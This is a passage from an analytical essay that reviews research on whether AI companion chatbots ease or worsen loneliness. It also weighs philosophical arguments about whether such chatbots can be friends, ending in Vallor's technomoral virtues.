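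In a study at the University of British Columbia, only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to the university's account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Talking to the chatbot, Sam, helped no more than writing one sentence a day. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a peer, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

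The human partners had some advantages besides being human. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the students had briefly met their partners face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also suggest lunch or introduce someone to other people. If texting helped for that reason, the students gained a real benefit of human company, but the result is little evidence about whose messages are more comforting. First-year students, unlike a housebound widower such as Walter, are also surrounded by people who want new friends.

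In the trial, Sam was a poor use of the students' time compared with texting a peer, but it neither reduced nor increased their loneliness compared with writing a sentence a day. The writing comparison is better evidence of whether Sam harmed them because it is closer to life without a companion, in which researchers don't normally give students someone to text.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. However, the trial could have missed a small effect. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between them has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, although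 adjusting for people's earlier scores would reduce it.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who did reported larger effects on their relationships. They call this a possible cause for concern. But participants had rated the effect from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the researchers measured its size as the distance from the neutral point, 4, so a rating of 1 counted the same as a rating of 7. The result suggests that seeing a companion as humanlike goes with stronger effects, but it doesn't show that those effects are harmful.

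OpenAI and MIT's four-week ChatGPT trial in 2025, which showed people's preferences shifting towards AI, also measured loneliness. The researchers varied the conversation topic and randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice. Conversations on personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

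Participants who used ChatGPT more each day also ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. VanderWeele and Teubner rely on this trial, but it randomly assigned only voices and topics, not how much people used ChatGPT. Those who were already lonely may have talked to it for longer.

None of these trials shows that assigning participants a companion made them lonelier, on average, than having none. Kirk and colleagues likewise found no average effect of relationship-seeking on health, though both of their groups used a chatbot. But people paid by a researcher to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day may have little in common with people who seek one out and use it for hours.

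### People who choose companions

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Participants completed a survey, and 237 also shared their chats, which contained 464,687 messages.

Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with one using words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those who shared chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship, although some of these conversations were romantic role-play. Asking people why they use a chatbot therefore misses much of the companionship.

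People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 standard deviations lower on well-being than other users. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots more intensively and those who disclosed more about themselves, although more intensive use in general went with higher well-being. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size.

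A gap of almost half a standard deviation is large compared with the effects in the trials. But it could arise even if companions help everyone who uses them, because of self-selection, in which people who choose something already differ from those who don't. Suppose that 100 lonely people would score 70 out of 100 for loneliness without a companion, and 100 sociable people would score 30. Forty of the lonely people and ten of the sociable ones start using a companion, which reduces each user's loneliness by 5 points. (The numbers are invented.) The averages are then

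users: (40 × 65 + 10 × 25) / 50 = 57,

non-users: (60 × 70 + 90 × 30) / 150 = 46.

Users are 11 points lonelier than non-users, although the companion has helped every one of them. This is reverse causation, because loneliness leads to companion use. The same problem affects the Gallup survey's finding that young people with AI friends were lonelier.

Zhang and colleagues accounted for factors such as age, gender and the size of people's social networks. But two people with equally small networks can differ in how much this bothers them, and the unhappier one may be more likely to seek an AI companion and confide in it. So although the study gives a good picture of who is at risk, it is weak evidence on whether companions cause that risk.

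In other groups, the correlation is reversed. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not. The difference was largest among those with the least human contact. But among people who used AI this way, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people.

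Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found no direct link between amount of use and loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), social network size and problematic use predicted loneliness better. Self-selection can bias all these surveys, making companions look either more helpful or more harmful than they are. For example, an older person who manages to set up an AI companion may also be healthier or get more help from family.

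### Following people for a year

One way to investigate whether using chatbots for companionship causes loneliness, or the reverse, is to see which comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the 2,149 participants lived in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and that 979 of them completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. In any one survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

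People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Loneliness and chatbot use could therefore reinforce each other, which would support both the defenders' claim that companions attract lonely people and the critics' claim that companions can make them lonelier.

However, the second effect appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still later used chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a significant fall in connection. Scores on the broader measure were more stable, so they may change too slowly to show an effect within four months. Alternatively, the effect may be limited to a passing feeling of isolation, or be due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe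 their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

Knowing which change came first does not rule out a common cause. Suppose Priya's closest colleague starts to drift away in March. She turns to an AI companion in April, and by August the friendship is over. Her chatbot use came before the worst of her loneliness, but the fading friendship caused both. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as break-ups and moves, but a survey can easily miss a slow change like this.

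Zhang and colleagues also followed up their Character.AI users about a year later. *Living with AI Companions* reports that 439 of the 1,182 people responded, and 108 of those 439 had stopped using the app. After the researchers controlled for people's original well-being and current use, earlier use had no significant direct link with later well-being.

They did find an indirect link through time spent with other people in person. To estimate a link of this kind, researchers multiply the strengths of its two steps. Each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 higher well-being. The indirect link was therefore about

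−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations.

That would move someone in the middle of a line of 100 people by less than one place. It is also weak evidence about cause, because the researchers measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey.

### Comparing Replika users with similar people

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with self-selection by comparing companion users with people who resembled them beforehand. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected everything they had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first appearance in a Replika community. They compared these users with people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who did not post about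 AI assistants.

First, they matched people by their estimated likelihood of becoming Replika users, judging from their earlier activity. Then they applied a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before).

Suppose, using invented numbers, the share of posts mentioning loneliness rises from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among similar people who don't use it. The estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes changes that affect everyone, such as those caused by a pandemic.

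Yuan and colleagues found that people expressed more grief and wrote more about relationships after joining a Replika community, which the researchers partly see as healthy. But the users' posts also contained more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews with 18 companion users, the researchers heard about emotional support and practice for social situations, as well as over-reliance and withdrawal from other people.

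The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. Someone whose marriage is about to end may look just like her match until the month she downloads the app, and the method would then attribute the effects of her divorce to Replika. The date of a first post is also not the date of first use, and some people may have joined a Replika forum because something had gone wrong with their companion.

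A forum also gives people a new place to write about their feelings. Someone who had been lonely for years without mentioning it might start writing about it there, and software that counts words about loneliness would record more of them. So the study is better evidence that something changes around the time people join these communities than that Replika makes them lonelier.

### Two weeks without AI

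Researchers can avoid most of these problems by taking AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked access to 36 AI services and checked whether participants had used their ChatGPT account on another device.

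Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than a shorter break did. The confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. People who took the longer break also saw others in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (by 0.10). The difference between the groups in how many people they talked to each day grew over the two weeks. Working hours, mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

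Participants' accounts suggest how this happened. Some asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. Of the written answers, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something the writer would otherwise have got from AI, and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% described better social lives, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed results.

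Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use between the groups by then, although the people who had taken the longer break said they were using it less. Perhaps they had revived friendships that carried on without further effort. But only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, so the apparent increase in the difference may not be real.

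Participants knew how long they had given up AI for, and those who completed the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus. Some may have expected to feel less lonely and answered accordingly. Their mood scores did not improve, which counts somewhat against this, since people who wanted to report benefits would probably have reported better moods too. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), but an analysis that corrected for this gave similar results.

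The trial did not specifically study AI companions. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

The people in this trial generally had someone else to ask for a recipe. For people like them, giving up a companion might reduce loneliness even more, because companions compete more directly with friends. But Walter might have nobody else to ask, and two weeks without his companion could make him lonelier. The trial does support one step in the critics' argument, since it shows that AI can displace human contact without anyone intending it to.

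### The results side by side

| Study | People and duration | Comparison | Random? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 227 adults, 15 minutes | A person, YouTube, doing nothing | Yes | Companion and person each reduced loneliness by about 7 points out of 100 |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 676 adults, 7 days | Only reporting loneliness | Yes | About 6 points of relief per chat, with no sign that it built up |
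| Li and colleagues | 296 students, 2 weeks | Texting a peer, keeping a journal | Yes | Chatbot no better than the journal; only texting a peer helped |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Word games | Yes | No significant overall effect |
| OpenAI–MIT trial | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | Yes, except amount of use | Slightly more loneliness with personal topics than open-ended ones |
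| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 Character.AI users, one survey | Users with other main purposes | No | Well-being 0.48 standard deviations lower with companionship as main purpose |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults, 12 months | Earlier and later answers | No | Isolation predicted use; use predicted isolation on one of two measures |
| *Living with AI Companions* | 439 Character.AI users, 12 months | Less engaged users | No | No direct link with later well-being; indirect links of about −0.02 |
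| Yuan and colleagues | 3,451 Replika users, 2 years of posts | Similar Reddit users | No | More language of loneliness and depression, but also more about relationships |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | Giving up AI for one day | Yes | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after the longer break |

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from their different lengths. Loneliness can ease within minutes of a chat, but friendships take months to make a difference. Studies that measure loneliness straight after a chat therefore tend to favour companions, while any harm from companions displacing friendships would show up mainly in longer studies. Unfortunately, the year-long studies did not randomly assign participants.

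The comparison group matters just as much. Companions look better than sitting alone without a phone, about as useful as a one-sentence diary, and worse than a fellow student who might become a friend. These results are compatible because a companion could reduce a user's loneliness even if a stranger would reduce it more.

Volunteers in a trial may respond differently from people who choose a companion. Many volunteers are not especially lonely, so a companion has less loneliness to relieve. They also talk to it for a fixed time and know the trial will end, so they are less likely to neglect their friends or become attached. Trials can therefore understate both the benefits and the harms for people like Walter and Dana. Surveys of users include such people but cannot easily separate the companion's effects from the reasons they wanted one.

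An average can also hide opposite effects. If a companion makes 90 people in 100 less lonely by 1 point each and the other ten lonelier by 9 points each, the average change is

(90 × (−1) + 10 × 9) / 100 = 0.

A trial that reports only this average would show no effect, even though the companion seriously harmed ten people. The surveys suggest that effects may vary with how much human contact people have and how dependent they become, but researchers need large trials to test this, because a harm to one person in ten would be very hard to detect with 183 participants.

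The studies also used different chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues used GPT-3 in their single-session experiment in 2023, while some later studies used much more capable models. Better models may comfort people more, but they may also compete more strongly with human company.

A more informative trial would recruit lonely people who want an AI companion and randomly assign half to get one immediately and half to get one after six months. This would resemble real use more closely than assigning Replika to volunteers, and researchers could compare users with similar people who were still waiting. Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence that companions bring short-term relief is stronger than the evidence for either side's long-term claims. There is no good reason to think the average user suffers serious harm within a few weeks, but existing studies could easily have missed a small harm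 that builds up over years.

### What the questionnaires leave out

Most of these studies measure only part of flourishing. De Freitas and colleagues used a three-question loneliness scale with items such as "I feel left out". Zhang and colleagues used six questions, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. These questions cover happiness and part of relationships, two of the six domains in VanderWeele's questionnaire. They barely measure meaning, and they don't measure physical health, character or financial security. For example, a user could spend money he needs on virtual gifts for his companion without affecting his loneliness score.

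Researchers measure a user's relationships by asking the user, not the people around him. A user might feel well supported after his companion takes his side, while his sister feels estranged from him. Loneliness scales also don't test whether people can still apologise, listen to a dull story or tolerate being contradicted. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of sycophantic chatbots comes closer by asking how people felt about talking to others.

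Autonomy has also received little attention in these studies. Zhao and colleagues did ask whether people felt able to act on their own choices. They found no significant difference at the end of the fortnight, but two weeks later those who had taken the longer break felt more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations. This measures how in control people felt, and people can feel in control while being influenced without knowing it.

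Loneliness scores are also ambiguous because, as Priya's case illustrated, they can improve either when people see more of others or when they stop wanting to. Researchers can partly distinguish the two by recording how many people participants see and how much company they want, as some of these studies did. If loneliness fell and both of these fell too, the companion might be making people want less company.

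## Friendship and simulated care

A person can feel cared for, and say so on a questionnaire, even when nobody cares about them. Walter, the housebound widower, has no visitors. Suppose his AI companion asks about his hip every morning, reminds him to take his tablets and says it was worried when he slept late. The conversation is pleasant and the reminder is useful. But on the usual view of today's systems, the companion has no feelings and so was not worried. Critics conclude that it is not his friend. Even if they are right, it may still be good for him without being a friend.

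### Aristotle's three kinds of friendship

Philosophers who write about friendship with AI usually start from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. Aristotle thought that people love what is useful, pleasant or good, so he distinguished three kinds of friendship. Friends of utility value each other for some benefit, as business partners might. Friends of pleasure enjoy each other's company. Both kinds of friendship tend to end when the benefit or enjoyment does. Friends of virtue love each other for their good character. Their friendship lasts, but it is rare, partly because it takes time. Aristotle cites a proverb that people cannot know each other until they have "eaten salt together".

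In a friendship of virtue, each friend wishes the other well for the other's own sake, and both know it. Aristotle points out that it would be ridiculous to wish wine well, because a drinker who hopes his wine will keep only wants to drink it. Goodwill between two people is not friendship either unless it is returned and both know of it.

Friends of utility and pleasure also wish each other well, but only insofar as they find each other useful or pleasant. So a companion that entertains Walter but doesn't wish him well is, like the wine, not even a friend of pleasure in Aristotle's sense.

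### Why a companion is not a friend

The simplest argument is that companions don't care about their users. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, holds that ideal friends are close, enjoy doing things together and care about each other for the other's sake. Chatbots cannot care about anyone, at least at present, so they cannot be ideal friends.

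The reason Walter gets his reminders matters because it affects whether the good treatment will last. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) describes a heartless vet who treats animals very well but only for the money, and who would harm them just as readily if that paid better. A friend who cares about Walter would refuse to mislead him for a fee. His companion treats him well for as long as its maker trains it to, and the maker, like the vet, may be acting only for the money.

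Lott and Hasselberger mainly argue that Walter cannot be a friend to his companion. On their view, being a friend means caring about another's good for its own sake, and the companion has no good of its own. They liken the companion to a car and contrast it with a camel. Fresh oil is good for a car and cacti are good for a camel, but a car is in good condition only if it does what people want cars to do, while a camel's heart and lungs keep it alive whatever anyone wants from it.

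Users could reply that they love the character, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger answer with an imaginary chatbot called Lamentbot, which plays a character in despair so that therapists can practise on it. A virus that made the character happy would break the product. So what is good for the character can be bad for the software, but neither gives users something to care about for its own sake. People designed both for their own purposes, and the character's happiness is only fictional. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users could sensibly be upset about what they had lost, but they would have been confused to worry that their companions were suffering.

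If this is right, Walter lacks someone to care for as well as someone who cares about him. Aristotle thought that friendship consists more in loving than in being loved. His example is mothers who give their children to others to raise and are content to see them prosper, even if the children never love them back. Walter could bake a cake for a neighbour, but nothing he could do for his companion would make its life better.

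Something made for a purpose can still have a good of its own. Breeders produce guard dogs to serve people, yet a guard dog's life can go well or badly for the dog, and Lott and Hasselberger accept that people can be friends with animals. Their argument therefore depends on today's AI companions having no life that can go well or badly for them, and they limit the argument to existing systems.

In May 2026 the philosopher Grace Helton combined both arguments. According to Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, two individuals can be friends only if

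1. each cares about the other for the other's sake, and
2. this caring disposes each of them to give the other care, again for the other's sake.

The companion fails the first requirement because it doesn't care about Walter, although it can give him care in the sense that its words comfort him. Walter may care about the companion, at least in the sense of being attached to it and wanting to benefit it. But he fails the second requirement because he cannot give it care for its own sake. The companion's only interests derive from human purposes, as a swimming pool's "interest" in being fit to swim in does.

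Walter might object that he is disposed to care for his companion, whether or not it can benefit. A man who jumps into a river to save what he takes for a child is surely disposed to help, even if it turns out to be a log. Helton replies that friendship is valuable partly because friends can help each other, so whether Walter has this disposition should depend on what the companion is like as well as on what he feels. People may disagree about that, but if the companion does not care about Walter, they are still not friends.

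A reader asked how anyone could be confident that language models have no desires. Helton answered that desires require experiences such as pleasure and pain, and compared language models to the human visual system, which learns and makes complex predictions even though nobody thinks it has desires.

### The case for robot friendship

The philosopher John Danaher is the best-known defender of friendship with machines. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that robots can plausibly be friends of virtue. In an earlier essay, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he lists four conditions for such a friendship: friends share values and interests, are honest with each other, regard each other as equals, and spend time together in varied settings.

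Danaher points out that nobody can see into a friend's mind. People judge from behaviour whether a friend shares their values, so he argues that a robot that behaved just as well should count as a friend too. He thought the robots of the time did not yet behave well enough.

People judge whether a friend cares by how the friend behaves, but they also want the care to be real. Suppose Tom learned that his oldest friend had disliked him for 20 years and taken money from Tom's father to keep him company. The friend's perfect performance would not console him. Behaviour is also weaker evidence of care when it comes from an AI companion. Makers can train a companion to say "I care about you" whether or not it cares, so Walter learns little from the words, just as Tom learns little from a companion's agreement if it would have agreed anyway. Ryland (2021) gives a similar example in *It's Friendship,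 Jim, but Not as We Know It*. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, will talk about dinosaurs for as long as Ryland likes without sounding bored, but this hardly shows that it is interested in them.

Danaher also argues that robots can be friends of utility or pleasure, and he thinks such friendships can be one-sided. That stretches Aristotle's definition, but a companion can still be useful and enjoyable. He adds that robots might improve friendships between people. If a machine helped Walter with his tablets and shopping list, a neighbour who dropped in could play cards with him instead of looking after him, which would make their friendship more equal.

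Ryland defends friendship with robots differently, by treating friendship as a matter of degree. On this view, only mutual goodwill is necessary, while empathy, shared activities, equality and special duties each make a friendship stronger. Ryland's examples include Bill, a work friend with whom one shares goodwill and after-work drinks, and Sam, an old friend with whom one also shares empathy and a sense of obligation. Both are real friends, but Sam is a closer one. Ryland thinks people can already have a weak friendship with some social robots.

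Ryland's view that friendship comes in degrees describes human friendships well, but a robot must have goodwill to reach even the lowest degree. Ryland argues in a footnote that social robots meet this condition because their makers design them to interact with people and program them not to harm anyone. Lott and Hasselberger reply that this does not show that robots care about people. A lawnmower that stops when someone touches the blade guard is also designed not to harm anyone, but it has no goodwill toward people. Today's companions therefore do not seem to be friends even to a small degree by Ryland's own standard.

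### What follows if a companion is not a friend

The companion isn't Walter's friend, but that doesn't make it bad for him. His radio isn't his friend either, and he would be worse off without it. Tiberius accepts that companions can be fun, give useful advice and help some people get better at talking to their friends, but she thinks a world where companions replaced human relationships would be a dystopia.

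Lott and Hasselberger go further. They grant that companions may bring some people limited benefits, but argue that friendship is the only true solution to loneliness, that no tool can be a friend, and that the idea of a technological fix for loneliness is therefore conceptually confused. However, a tool can help people reach their friends, as a hearing aid or a wheelchair does, and it can relieve loneliness without curing it, as a painkiller helps someone with a broken leg.

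Critics need a further argument to show that a companion is bad for its user. They might argue that the companion displaces friends or, as Helton does in an accompanying essay, that the user is trying to make a friend and is bound to fail. Other critics argue that simulated care deceives or degrades the user.

### Whether the comfort depends on a mistake

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, made the classic argument about deception in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, before chatbots could hold a conversation. He argues that owners can benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they "systematically delude themselves" about their relationship with it. In his view, this delusion breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately, and makers act unethically in so far as they encourage it. In recent research described in Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for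 human connection* (2026), he argues that chatbots and avatars offer lonely people, particularly older ones, only an illusion of social connection and could leave them more isolated.

In De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment, a companion eased loneliness even in people who did not take it for a person. Much of the comfort clearly did not depend on mistaking the software for a person, though the groups were too small to show whether that mistake added any.

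Sparrow could reply that people can know a companion is software and still half-believe that it likes them. One response is that these users are pretending. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) applies the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, on which a story or a toy is a prop in a game of make-believe. A cup can be a stethoscope when children play doctors, and adults watching a horror film feel something like fear without believing they are in danger. A chatbot's text can be a prop in the same way, so users can be moved by its affection without believing in it.

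Some users describe their chatbot use as a kind of pretending. One woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels that she knows are untrue. A person who used a chatbot to imitate someone who had died told researchers, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him".

Users of AI companions may find it harder to keep pretence separate from real life than readers of novels do. A novel's text is fixed, but a companion replies, and Voinea and colleagues note that users and chatbots build the fiction together, often from facts about the user's life. Walter's companion, for example, asks about his real bad hip. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious, so the pretence may also turn into belief.

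Asking what a user would do when something is at stake helps to tell pretence from belief. A user who only pretends that his companion misses him will still go into hospital for an operation. If he puts off the operation so that the companion won't be lonely, he has stopped pretending. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, similarly distinguishes users who are deluded from those who are playing a game. Hornsby holds that neither kind of "quasi-friendship" is inherently bad and that some people may gain a lot from one, but that both are worth less than human friendship and have no place in an ideal life.

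Self-deception lies between pretending and being fooled. Kaczmarek, in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?*, imagines a man who knows that his AI girlfriend is a bot but lets her declarations of love seduce him. Kaczmarek thinks this may breach a duty to try not to be wrong about oneself and the world. But other considerations can outweigh that duty, and people who breach it rarely deserve blame. A man might reasonably tell himself that he shouldn't settle for a simulation, but if the simulation eased his loneliness, it wouldn't be a stranger's place to tell him that.

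Kaczmarek is more convincing than Sparrow about users. Most people hold some comforting illusions about themselves, and a lonely man's belief that his companion is fond of him seems no worse than a bad singer's belief in his talent. Sparrow is more convincing about makers. A company that presents a companion's affection as fiction does not obviously wrong a user who enjoys the story. But a company that leads him to think the affection is real deceives him, even if he is happier for it, and if it does so to sell him a subscription, it also manipulates him.

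Makers can reduce the risk through design. The philosopher Alexis Elder (2016), writing about robots for patients, recommends robots that are unlikely to fool anyone. Elder's example is Paro, a robot seal, which people are less likely to confuse with the real thing because they seldom meet seals. A companion that chats like a person lacks this safeguard, so its maker has more reason to make clear what it is in other ways.

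### Whether treating a chatbot as a person is degrading

Some philosophers object even when nobody is deceived. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that people who treat chatbots as persons offend their own dignity. The argument relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of respect. If a man is standing on someone's foot, she can demand that he move without having to persuade him that the world would be better if he did. In doing so she claims authority over him, but she also treats him as someone who can understand moral claims and make them himself, so the respect is mutual.

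A chatbot cannot respond to moral claims, so it cannot return this respect. Van der Rijt and colleagues conclude that users who show it such respect acknowledge an authority that does not acknowledge theirs, which is a form of submission. They compare this to the legend that Caligula wanted to make his horse a consul and have senators heed its opinions. Asking a chatbot for a weather forecast is harmless, because it implies nothing about the chatbot's moral standing. Companions are the most extreme case, since their whole purpose is to be treated as persons. Benefits to the user do not justify this treatment, because putting one's interests above one's dignity is itself a failure of self-respect.

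This argument moves too quickly from acting as if something had authority to granting it authority. A father who asks a teddy bear's permission to sit down has not submitted to the bear. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that many users are consciously playing make-believe, but reply that companies do not always present companions that way and that even savvy users may sometimes be fooled. Those lapses, and the companies that encourage them, are a reason to worry, but they don't show that Walter degrades himself by wishing his companion goodnight.

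One-sided courtesy isn't generally degrading either. Parents talk to newborn babies as if they could answer, and nurses speak politely to patients with advanced dementia who can no longer return the respect. These people matter morally in a way that a chatbot does not, but the examples show that courtesy doesn't become submission just because it isn't returned.

The argument is stronger when users put a companion's supposed wishes above their own lives. If Dana turned down a date because her companion said it would be hurt, she would be giving up something important to satisfy a demand that nobody was entitled to make. The argument is also somewhat persuasive when people have no choice. Thanking a toaster is a harmless joke, as van der Rijt and colleagues say, but being forced to thank it would be humiliating. If a care home replaced Walter's weekly visitor with a chatbot and expected him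 to confide in it, he could fairly feel insulted, though by the people who decided he was not worth an hour of their time rather than by the chatbot.

### If companions had interests or experiences

Most of these arguments depend on what today's systems are like. A future companion might be able to feel pleasure and pain but care nothing for its user. Another might also care about the user for the user's own sake.

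| Argument | It has experiences and interests | It also cares about the user |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't care (Tiberius) | Still holds | Fails |
| It has no good of its own (Lott and Hasselberger) | Fails | Fails |
| Care must go both ways (Helton) | Still holds, although the user could now care for it | Fails |
| The comfort depends on a mistake (Sparrow) | Still holds for users who think it cares | Fails for them, since they are right |
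| It cannot return respect (van der Rijt and colleagues) | Still holds, unless it can also respond to moral claims | Still holds, unless it can also respond to moral claims |

Experiences alone would therefore not make a companion a friend, but they would create new duties towards it. Walter would have to consider whether deleting the companion would harm it, and the company would be selling the companionship of a being that could not leave.

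Even an AI companion that cared about its user might not be a friend. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, an essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, assumes that AI systems could return people's care in attitude as well as behaviour, but still gives a "qualified no" to the question of whether they could be friends. It holds that care between friends must be autonomous as well as genuine. A companion built to love whoever paid the subscription might fail that test. But people do not choose to love their children from a neutral starting point either, so a defender of the test would have to explain why training undermines love when evolution does not.

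### A widower and a student

Walter's companion is no more his friend than a student's companion is hers, but what they lose by using one can be very different. Suppose the student, Ella, is in her first year at university, and her flatmates often ask her to eat with them. She usually stays in her room and talks to her companion, which she finds easier.

Ella has people nearby who could come to care about her, and each evening with the companion is one she could have spent getting to know them. Li and colleagues' trial of first-year students suggests that the choice matters for people like her. She can lose out even if she believes nothing false about the companion. There would be little to object to if she talked to it for 20 minutes and then went to dinner.

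Walter doesn't give up any friends by talking to his companion. On Helton's argument, relief from loneliness could outweigh what is bad about trying to befriend a chatbot, and for Walter it plausibly does. Kaczmarek would not blame him if he sometimes let himself feel liked. The dignity argument applies equally to his evenings and Ella's and doesn't account for the benefits to either of them, so it is a poor guide to whether either should stop.

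The companion relieves Walter's feeling of loneliness, but he is still isolated, with nobody to sit with him in hospital. If he has a niece who rings on Sundays, a good companion might suggest that he invite her to visit. If she hears that he has a companion and rings less often, he could lose the one person who cares about him without feeling any lonelier.

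## Technomoral virtue and the practice of friendship

If Walter's niece rings less often because he has a companion, she may also lose some of the practice that makes her patient and attentive. On Sundays she has the tiresome work of hearing the story about the boiler again, noticing when he says he is fine but isn't, and sometimes giving up an afternoon to drive him to the clinic.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor made a similar point about robots that look after people. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), she argued that caring for someone brings moral goods to the carer, and that robots could deprive carers of these goods. She did not reject the robots altogether, because in some settings they could help people go on caring. A machine that lifted Walter out of the bath, for instance, might leave his niece with the energy to talk to him. But according to a review of her 2016 book *Technology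 and the Virtues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also holds that there are troubles "a good human being will not avoid", an idea she takes from the Confucian philosopher Mengzi.

Friends look after each other, so the argument also applies to people who use AI companions. When Ella stays in her room while her flatmates eat, she misses out on their care and the chance to care for them.

### Virtues as habits

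Vallor works in virtue ethics, which treats a virtue as a lasting trait of character, such as honesty or patience, that a person develops through practice. She looks for what Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist accounts of this practice have in common. Riseup's *Shannon Vallor's "technomoral virtues"*, a reader's summary, quotes her description of how a beginner follows the example of people she admires and repeatedly does the right thing, or nearly the right thing. Actions that once seemed painful become easier and eventually pleasant, which makes it possible to form more demanding habits. For example, Ella might find it painful to apologize the first time she eats a flatmate's food, but after several more apologies she might manage one without making excuses.

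Because an act can be right in one situation and wrong in another, Vallor adds six elements of moral self-cultivation to habit. People must understand their relationships and roles, examine themselves, take charge of their own moral development, notice what matters morally, judge well how to act, and extend concern to the right beings to the right degree. Extending concern appropriately is unusually hard with an AI companion, because users have to decide whether it deserves any.

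Vallor thinks new technology makes this old discipline more urgent. It changes people's habits too fast for anyone to foresee the results, so fixed rules and calculations of consequences are poor guides. She proposes twelve "technomoral" virtues for living well in these conditions, including humility, justice, civility, flexibility, perspective and magnanimity. Most have familiar names, but people have to practise them in a new setting.

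The other six virtues matter most for companions. The table gives Vallor's definitions of them in brief and applies them to Ella.

| Virtue | What it involves | With her flatmates, Ella might have to | With her companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Respect for truth, and skill in expressing it | Tell one of them that his singing keeps her awake | She can be blunt, since nobody will be hurt |
| Self-control | Choosing, and ideally wanting, what contributes most to flourishing | Let someone else finish a story | She can interrupt, but must decide when to stop |
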